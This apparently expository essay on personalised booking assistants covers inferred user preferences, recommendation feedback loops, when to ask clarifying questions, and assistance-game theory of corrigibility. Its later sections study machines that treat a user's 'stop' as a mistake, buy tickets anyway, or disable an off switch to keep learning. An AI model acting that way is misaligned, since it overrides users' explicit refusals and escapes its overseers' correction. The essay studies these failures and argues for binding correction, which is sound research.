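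The size of these effects depends on how the experimenters reveal the user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found that explicit statements produce stronger bias than subtle hints, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also warns that results vary with the cue used. Experiments that give a model a full profile may therefore overstate what happens in ordinary conversations. Little research examines how a model's inferences about users affect them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, covered only facts that users had stated, and calls the effect of inferred facts an important gap.

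An editable profile would let users correct these guesses, for example by deleting an entry such as "willing to pay for comfort, based on an email about your pension". But the profile has to contain the estimate the assistant actually uses, and Kantharuban and colleagues' results show that asking a model what influenced it isn't enough to identify that estimate. Deleting related facts may not be enough either. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about users' jobs, the models relied on the users' financial records instead, and the gap in insurance prices grew by as much as 40%. Blocking the financial records shrank the gap in flight prices to $17 or less for the leading models. For most of the capable models, a numerical price limit also nearly closed the gap, so a user who says "under $150" is safer than one who says "cheap".

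### Cheap options lead to cheap purchases

When an assistant acts on its prior, it also influences the data it will learn from. Suppose four otherwise identical flights cost $200, $250, $400 and $450, and the assistant shows only the first two because it assumes that people want low fares. A user who prefers more expensive flights chooses the $250 flight.

What this purchase reveals depends on which options the assistant thinks the user rejected. Suppose that β is 1 and each additional $100 in price raises or lowers a flight's score by one unit, depending on the user's taste. If the assistant assumes the user chose between the two flights it showed, the purchase is 1.6 times as likely from a user who prefers more expensive flights as from one who prefers cheaper ones. If it assumes the user chose among all four, the purchase is 4.5 times as likely from a user who prefers cheaper flights.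 In the second case, the assistant would treat the purchase as confirming a prior that it contradicts. If the assistant had shown just one flight, the purchase would reveal almost nothing about the user's price preference.

The error can spread to other users. If the company fits its next hierarchical model to these purchases, travellers will seem to have lower and more similar price limits than they do, and the resulting prior will be harder for each new user to move.

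*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated this loop in recommendation systems trained on choices that their earlier recommendations had shaped. Users' behaviour became more alike with each cycle, and the users pushed hardest towards everyone else's choices lost the most. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, reproduced the main result and found a much stronger effect when the system retrained repeatedly than when it trained once. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the loop also shifted the system's record of users' tastes away from their original preferences.

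Feedback loops don't always make users' choices more alike. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compared several kinds of recommendation system and found that some made users' purchases much more alike, while two made them less alike when users followed most of the recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) tested a statistical correction for the loop. The correction kept users' choices more varied in a simulation where the loop had made them alike, but made them more alike in a simulation where the loop hadn't.

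A booking assistant can avoid the worst of the problem by recording which flights it showed and comparing each purchase only with those. It can also include one more expensive flight in some of its lists. Most users will ignore it with little inconvenience, and the few who choose it will give the assistant evidence it couldn't get from a list of only cheap flights. The assistant could also ask users about price.

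### Holiday habits and work trips

A prior can also become wrong for a user it once fitted. Suppose a traveller books their own holidays and has chosen the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights 12 more times than the more expensive one. Combined with the learned prior, these choices put the odds that they prefer cheaper flights at about 2.6 million to 1. The traveller then starts flying for work, where their employer pays and more expensive tickets earn more airline points. If the assistant treats all the bookings as evidence about one set of weights, the traveller will have to choose the more expensive flight 15 times before the assistant stops booking the cheaper one. If the assistant started again from the learned prior when the work trips began, they would have to choose it only three times.

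Tests of AI assistants don't always allow for this. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether an assistant can fill in missing details from a user's past. For example, a user who chose cheap restaurants and a compact rental car probably wants an economy seat. When the current conversation gave no clue and the user had never made that choice before, even GPT-5 scored 21 out of 100 with the full history, and 40 with a method that keeps a written hypothesis about the user's preference and checks it against past behaviour.

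The test assumes that each preference persists across a user's sessions. Almost half of the histories contain some choices that conflict with that preference, and the right answer is always the preference with the most support. All the methods did worse with more conflicting evidence. But a real user who flies economy on holiday and stays in five-star hotels for work may have consistent preferences that depend on who pays. An assistant trained to find the dominant preference would always get one of the two kinds of trip wrong.

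An assistant can also use personal information in a task where it doesn't belong. One of the neutral requests in Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment was "I have a meeting in Chicago", which sounds like a work trip. If an employer is paying, the user's savings are irrelevant to the choice of flight. The researchers argue that using an email about a retirement account to choose a flight violates the expectations under which the user shared it, even if the user gets a better flight.

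The usual remedy is to keep separate estimates for each context, but this leaves the assistant with less data for each. A hierarchical model can share some of the evidence between contexts by treating a user's weights on work trips as their usual weights plus an adjustment. If a traveller pays up to $40 for a later departure on holiday, and other travellers pay $70 more on work trips than on personal ones, the assistant can start from $110 and correct that estimate using the traveller's first few work bookings. The assistant still has to recognise when the context has changed, for example from the card or account the traveller uses.

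## When should an assistant ask instead of assuming?

A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the assistant does, because every question takes some of the user's time. An assistant that can't tell whose money it is spending could ask, but one that asked about everything a request left out would be no quicker to use than a booking form.

Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the expected value of choosing after the answer minus the expected value of choosing now. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use it to define a good question. For flights, where r(x) is the score of flight x, the formula is

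value of asking = E[ max E[r(x) | answer] ] − max E[r(x)]

Each "max" picks the best flight given what the assistant knows at that point. The outer average in the first term weights each answer the user might give by how likely the assistant thinks it is.

In the JetBlue example, the user has bought a $400 ticket and the assistant must now choose between two JetBlue flights that differ only in price. The cheaper one scores 0. The more expensive one scores −1, 0 or +1, depending on the user's taste. Suppose the assistant can ask about price and will get a truthful answer.

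| | Uniform prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user prefers cheaper flights | 0.246 | 0.733 |
| Probability that the user prefers dearer flights | 0.414 | 0.077 |
| Booking without asking | Dearer | Cheaper |
| Expected score without asking | 0.168 | 0 |
| Expected score after the answer | 0.414 | 0.077 |
| Value of the question | 0.246 | 0.077 |

The question is worth about 0.25 units under the uniform prior and 0.08 under the learned one. Each value is the probability that the answer would change which flight the assistant books, because such a change always gains one unit. If answering takes the user 0.1 units of effort, the assistant should ask under the uniform prior and book the cheaper flight without asking under the learned one.

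A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. The assistant is also unsure whether this user likes JetBlue, but both of next week's flights are with JetBlue. The answer would slightly shift the assistant's estimate of the user's price preference, but under either prior it would book the same flight as before.

### A confident prior also suppresses the question

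The assistant calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, so a mistake in the prior affects whether it asks as well as what it books. If the user prefers more expensive flights, the answer would gain them a full unit, but an assistant with the learned prior values the question at 0.08 and doesn't ask. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against that preference, the value falls below 0.002. If the prior rules the preference out, as in the choice models that force the price weight to be negative, the value is zero and the assistant won't ask, however high the stakes.

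Assuming without asking is fine when the assistant is confident about what people usually want and is right, since most users would find the question pointless. But the assistant makes the same calculation when it is confident and wrong, so it skips the question then too.

One solution is to move the prior slightly closer to uniform. Suppose that before the user buys the $400 ticket, the designer mixes the learned prior with a 10% share of the uniform one. The starting probability that the user prefers more expensive flights then rises from 0.05 to 0.078. After the purchase it is 0.12 instead of 0.08, so the question is worth 0.12 units, slightly more than the 0.1 units lost by asking. A company could also ask a small random sample of users, regardless of the question's calculated value, to learn how often the prior is wrong.

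*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) widens the prior only where the evidence behind it is weak. In its example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by demonstration. The person may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people, so the robot learns something misleading about people. The method keeps what the robot learned about features the person taught well, discards what it learned about those the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. Like CAPE, the method chooses questions based on what is still uncertain, so the pairs now tend to differ in the neglected features.

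In simulations, this prior improved the robot's behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept the misleading lessons. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people each use four versions of the system, with and without the new prior and with and without an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. The prior and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

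In this study, the researchers told the system which features were uncertain, but a real robot would have to work that out. In the simulations, the robot sometimes wrongly flagged a feature that the person had taught well. It then threw away good information and started from a worse position. A booking assistant could make the same mistake by discarding a price preference the user had already made clear.

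### Final sales, refunds and the user's time

Suppose that getting the wrong flight for next week would be as bad for the user as losing $100, and that answering a question takes $2 worth of their time and attention. The learned prior gives about an 8% chance that the cheaper flight is the wrong one.

If the ticket is a final sale, booking without asking has an expected cost of $8 (8% of $100), so the assistant should ask. If the wrong flight were only as bad as losing $20, the expected cost would be $1.60, and the assistant should book without asking even though the sale is final.

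If the ticket is refundable, the user can correct a mistake. Suppose changing the booking takes $10 worth of effort and the user always notices a wrong flight in time. The expected cost of booking without asking is then only $0.80, less than the $2 cost of asking, so the assistant should book without asking. But a refundable ticket doesn't help a user who notices the mistake too late. If only half of the users with the wrong flight notice in time, the average cost of a mistake is $55 and the expected cost of not asking is $4.40, so the assistant should ask.

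These averages don't show which users are inconvenienced. Every user has to spend time answering a question, but if the assistant doesn't ask, only users with unusual preferences are affected. If it skips the same question every week, the same people have to correct it each time.

How much a question inconveniences the user also depends on when the assistant asks it. A user who is still typing can answer in seconds. If the user has left the assistant to plan a trip by itself, a question may delay the whole job until they come back, and by then fares may have gone up.

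### Assistants that calculate whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does this kind of calculation in ordinary language. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. It then proposes some questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each guess, and estimates how good its final response would be. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's time, is better than that of acting immediately. When the user can correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR counts what it would learn from the correction as a benefit of acting.

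On questions with several possible meanings, two rival methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. When users could also correct a wrong answer, in a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than all the other methods.

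Another test involved cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With no information about a user, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of that user's preferences, roughly as many as a system that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. When the researchers also gave it other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0%. These examples worked much like a learned prior, so information about what other people wanted helped even an assistant that could ask questions. A model trained specifically to ask good questions in these tasks satisfied 44%.

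More general reasoning didn't have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini still asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request. Language models played the users in all of these experiments, so we don't yet know how well REVOIR's imagined answers match those of real people.

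Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions instead of having it do the calculation each time. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The model, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who had the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

| | Before training | After training |
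|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The first row shows how much the model could guess from the request and its prior alone. Training didn't improve those guesses, so nearly all of the gain came from asking better questions. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

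Pranav M R and colleagues then tested both versions with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph in 456 sessions and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. Their final images were also modestly closer to the photograph. However, they read and wrote an average of 267 words instead of 195, because the questions and answers were longer. Counting questions therefore doesn't fully measure how much effort an assistant requires from its users.

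### Users who can't answer yet

The participants in that study could look at the target photograph throughout, but a traveller often has nothing like it to consult. They may be certain that they like low fares but have no idea how much more they would pay to leave after 8 a.m., because they have never had to decide.

If users have to guess, their answers are worth much less. Suppose that users with a definite price preference state it correctly only 80% of the time, and that indifferent users pick an answer at random. The value of the price question falls from 0.25 to 0.11 under the uniform prior, and from 0.08 to zero under the learned prior. With the learned prior, the assistant would book the cheaper flight even if the user said they preferred the more expensive one, because it would think it more likely that they had misspoken.

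*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants should help people form preferences instead of just asking for them. It uses a distinction from economics to divide features into three kinds. People can usually state what they want for search features, such as price and size. They need to see examples of experience features, such as the look of a neckline, and they need an explanation of credence features, such as the difference between two fabrics. The same feature can belong to different kinds for different people.

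The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a test in which simulated shoppers start with only a few preferences and develop more when the assistant gives them the right kind of help. The assistant can talk with the shopper for up to five turns before it recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

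Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had a full list of the shopper's preferences, but its conversations with shoppers succeeded only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations. None of the five models did better than 56% on clothes, films or books. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm things they had already said.

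Two of the models did no better when given a shopper's purchase history, which might have improved their first guess about what the shopper wanted. Fuller descriptions of the example items raised GPT-4.1 Mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that some of the problem was how the models presented options, not how well they could search.

COSHOP doesn't quite capture the idea that people construct their preferences, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target from the start and only has to discover what it implies. A real shopper's preferences might depend on which examples they saw first, which would leave no single right answer to score against. An assistant that helps people form preferences therefore also has some power to steer them, which is a particular concern if it earns a commission.

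Price is one of the easier features to ask about, and Saracay and colleagues classify it as a search feature. Trade-offs involving price are probably harder to ask about. An assistant could show the user Thursday's $200 flight at 6 a.m. and $320 flight at 10 a.m. and ask which they would take. The user can answer even if they have never decided how much a later departure is worth to them.

### What developers tell their models to do

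*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of OpenAI's guidelines for its models on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also reports new principles on helping users to understand and decide for themselves, which are close to what Saracay and colleagues recommend.

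The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) linked assumptions to questions more directly. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid such mistakes, it told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is an informal version of the value of information, since an action is sensitive to an assumption if a different answer from the user would change the action.

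Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which it uses to train Claude. The constitution says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following". It calls unstated wishes "background desiderata". *Glossary*, an online guide to the constitution's vocabulary, defines these as implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet even if the user might never mention them. A preference for the cheaper of two identical flights fits this definition well, and a model that follows it would normally assume the preference without asking.

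Both companies rely mainly on the model's judgement, but Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules make more sense when mistakes have severe consequences. That reasoning could support a rule that an assistant must always confirm before an expensive, nonrefundable purchase. Such a rule would protect users from a confident but wrong assumption, because the assistant would have to ask even when it estimated that the risk was low.

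Guidance like this is only useful if it covers cases where the right choice isn't obvious. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, but complained that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Models also don't always follow their guidance. KIberblick reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

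### Acting on an assumption and stating it

An assistant can also proceed without asking and tell the user what it assumed. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from the February 2025 version of the Spec that combines the two approaches: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." A booking assistant might write, "I booked the $200 flight at 6 a.m. because I assumed you'd rather save $120 than leave at 10. You can change it for free until tomorrow."

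In the refundable example, asking cost $2 and booking silently cost $4.40, because half of the users with the wrong flight didn't notice in time. Suppose a message stating the assumption raises the share who notice in time to 90%, and costs each user $0.20 to read. The average cost of a mistake falls from $55 to $19, and the expected cost is 8% of $19 plus $0.20, or about $1.72. Stating the assumption is then slightly better than asking and much better than booking silently.

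Stating the assumption also partly solves the problem of an assistant failing to ask a question it should have asked. A sentence is quick to read, so a designer can require one with every booking, even when the assistant finds no reason to ask. A user with unusual preferences can then see what the assistant has assumed about them and correct it for future trips as well.

This works only if the statement names the assumption that mattered. "I found you a great flight" gives the user nothing to disagree with. The stated reason also has to be the real one. Language models don't always act on the beliefs they state, as the untuned Gemma's flight recommendations showed.

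When a purchase can't be refunded, the assistant has to state its assumption before it pays. If it says it will book a $200 flight in an hour unless the user objects, the user may stay silent because they are asleep, not because they agree. It is therefore safer to wait for a reply before making expensive purchases. Stating an assumption only helps if the assistant drops it when the user objects.

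## Can a confident prior make a system discount correction?

An assistant that treats an objection as evidence weighs it against its prior. If the prior is strong enough, the assistant may conclude that a user who says "stop" has made a mistake. Researchers study this problem with assistance games, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines formally. In these games, a machine tries to satisfy a person's reward function, and both receive the same reward. Both know the prior, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine therefore has a reason to learn from the person, and the person has a reason to teach it.

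### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which gives the person U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

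A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without waiting, the machine can get only the larger of E[U] and 0. Its gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from letting the person decide is the value of information, which here comes from the person's decision instead of an answer to a question. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Once the machine is certain, the gain is zero, because the person's decision gives it no useful information.

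*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant decides whether to book an expensive hotel. If the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and waiting for approval is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. The more confident assistant still waits, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first case.

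A gain that small disappears if the user sometimes gives the wrong answer. Neth calculates that the confident assistant should book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. For the less confident assistant, the threshold is about 31%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to give the toddler an off switch. In their model, uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine reason to defer, while the person's unreliability counts against deferring. A machine that is certain what the person wants therefore has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake.

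### A user who says "stop"

Suppose an assistant is about to buy a flight that saves $100 but leaves earlier than the user's usual one. The purchase is worth +1 to a user who wants the saving, −1 to one who would rather leave later, and 0 if the assistant cancels it. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a machine off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. If r is the value of the purchase, noisily rational choice gives

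P("stop" | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(βr))

With a β of 3, a user says "stop" 95% of the time if they don't want the saving and 5% of the time if they do. "Stop" is therefore about 20 times as likely from a user who doesn't want the saving. The table compares an assistant that starts out 80% sure that the user wants the saving with one that starts out 99% sure.

| | 80% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of buying at once | 0.60 | 0.98 |
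| Expected value of waiting and obeying any "stop" | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Probability that the user wants the saving, after "stop" | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Expected value of buying anyway, after "stop" | −0.67 | +0.66 |

The first assistant infers that it was wrong and cancels, while the second treats the objection as a slip and buys the ticket. The second would also prefer not to give the user a chance to object. Both decisions change when the prior odds that the user wants the saving exceed 20 to 1.

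If the prior is accurate, the confident assistant will usually be right. Out of 10,000 users, 9,900 want the saving, and about 470 of them say "stop" by mistake. About 95 of the other 100 say it and mean it, but they get a ticket they explicitly tried to refuse. If the prior is too confident, as priors from language models often are, this will happen to more people than the prior implies.

The assumed rate of slips matters as much as the prior. A rate of 5% may be reasonable for hasty clicks, but few people say "stop" by accident. If only one in a thousand users who wanted the saving said "stop", the second assistant's probability that the user wants it would fall from 0.99 to about 0.09 after the objection, and it would cancel. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that explicit objections are as unreliable as clicks. However, Milli and Dragan (2019) found in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*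 that a model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily infer their goals better.

### When does disobedience help?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a machine that always obeys gives up some of the value it could provide. In their model, a person and a robot want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot learns what the person wants from these orders, which sometimes don't serve the person's own preferences.

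"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model that chooses the best action according to its posterior does at least as well as a blindly obedient one. Blind obedience is just as good only if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if a user who has always chosen late departures clicks on a 6 a.m. flight by accident, an assistant that overrides the click may serve them better. People who make more mistakes have more to gain from such a robot in the long run, although the robot also takes longer to learn from their orders.

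A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose an assistant considers only price, and a user orders a $250 flight because it leaves at 10 a.m. The other flights cost $200 and $300. A negative weight on price makes the $200 flight best and a positive weight makes the $300 flight best, so no preference about price can make the $250 flight the single best choice. The assistant will therefore treat the order as a mistake.

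In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

A prior can also make a robot ignore a sensible order. Milli and colleagues compared the Bayesian robot with one that ignores its prior and picks whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of the preference weights, the second robot follows a person's first order whenever some possible set of preferences would make that order best. The Bayesian robot may not, because its prior can outweigh the order. Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes can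 also change the Bayesian robot's actions, but not the other robot's. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

### Mistakes the machine doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in the machine's model of rewards. In one example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The risky action's value depends on a preference that only the person knows, and the two values are equally likely.

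The machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that its calculations don't account for. The error makes it calculate the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever information it receives about the person's preference, even if it is then ordered to shut down. In 5% of games this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so on average they lose by using the machine, whatever orders they give.

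Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. All of this is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes the machine's model is right. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that depends on a correct model isn't enough. The objection seems right, although a machine with a smaller error and more uncertainty might still defer.

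Even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational user, a machine may not defer if it has information the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, and the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it runs code for the older version without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly. Giving the user more information can even make the assistant defer less.

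### Keeping the prior broad

A broad prior gives objections more weight, but it can also make the assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who knows how much customers' preferences vary and builds a machine that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preference. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that increased its incentive to defer but reduced its value to customers. The loss was greater when the machine had more options.

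A broad prior also becomes narrower as the machine learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that a machine that has learned all it can about people's goals has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may avoid being switched off so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision, but a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch and consult those instead. Avoiding shutdown does little harm if the machine reaches the right answer, but a misspecified prior may prevent that.

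Using a prior over reward functions also assumes that the person has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being uncertain about which function a person has is different from being uncertain about whether they have one. For example, a traveller who can't rank sleep against savings may have no true weighting of the two for the assistant to find.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

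A machine can also check whether any of the preferences it considers would explain what the person did. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot does this by estimating β together with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, the person's behaviour looks close to random under all of them, and the robot has probably left out something that matters.

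In one simulation, a demonstration showed a robot how to keep a cup away from a person's body. The robot considered only efficiency and the cup's distance from a table and a laptop. It ended up with roughly equal probabilities for all the weights and with the lowest values of β, which correctly indicated that those factors didn't explain the demonstration.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then ask for clarification or, in some settings, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the user's "stop" would repeat the original failure. A low β means that the objection reveals little about the preferences the assistant knows about, so the assistant falls back on its prior and buys the ticket. Detecting the problem therefore helps only if the designer has made the assistant stop when it detects one.

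Milli and colleagues propose a different test. Their robot obeys the first ten orders, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it received. If it would have rejected too many, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. However, the robot can't correct any of the person's mistakes during those ten orders.

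Neither test is completely reliable. Bobu and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar wish can look like a slightly careless version of a familiar one, particularly to a system that considers many possible preferences. Carey describes a machine that can't distinguish two actions and always performs the worse one. It registers its predictions of the person's orders as perfect, so it never detects the problem.

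### Making "stop" binding

A designer can instead require the assistant to accept a correction regardless of what it believes about the user's preferences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes a mandate from an inferred preference. In the flight example, a user who says "stop" withdraws permission to spend their money, so the assistant should cancel even if it thinks they would like the ticket.

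In Carey's game, it helps if the machine always obeys a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations in which the shutdown order works. Rewarding it for shutting down can make even a working machine shut down unnecessarily. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the shutdown switch brings even a tiny benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it, but leaves open how to build such a machine.

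*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine separate scores for waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights put deference above everything else, so success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round is always to wait for the human, and proves an upper limit on the probability of failure when the machine has learned the scores only approximately.

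Such a machine waits even when it is right and the person is wrong. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept every correction and still leave the person worse off. To show that people benefit on average, he has to assume that they switch the machine off whenever that would be better, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average.

In the flight example, the assistant that is 99% sure loses about 0.04 units per purchase by always obeying "stop", if its prior is accurate. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a user who objected by mistake can tell the assistant to go ahead. If the assistant ignores a sincere objection, the user loses a full unit. Always obeying "stop" therefore seems worthwhile for purchases, although the same rule would be dangerous in a car with a child at the controls.

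### Language models without an explicit prior

These results describe machines that have a prior, update it with Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected value. They apply most directly to systems with a separate Bayesian learner, such as the one Arcanjo and colleagues built, if that learner also decides how to respond to objections. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer architecture used by current language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule.

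The theory suggests one way a language model that acts alone could fail, but it can't predict how often this will happen. The model may stop because its training rewarded following instructions, even if it still assumes the user wants the cheaper flight. It may also ignore an objection for reasons unrelated to any belief about the user.

Training could provide some of the protection that the theory attributes to uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses whether rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would produce a stable tendency to accept correction. This would fail if the tendency didn't carry over to situations unlike those in training. Nayebi objects that common training methods combine all of a model's norms into one score, so they don't guarantee that the model will put obeying the user ahead of finishing the task.

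A binding "stop" in the payment software can cancel any unpaid order as soon as the user objects, whatever the language model has concluded about what they want. This protects the user only if the assistant has no other way to pay.
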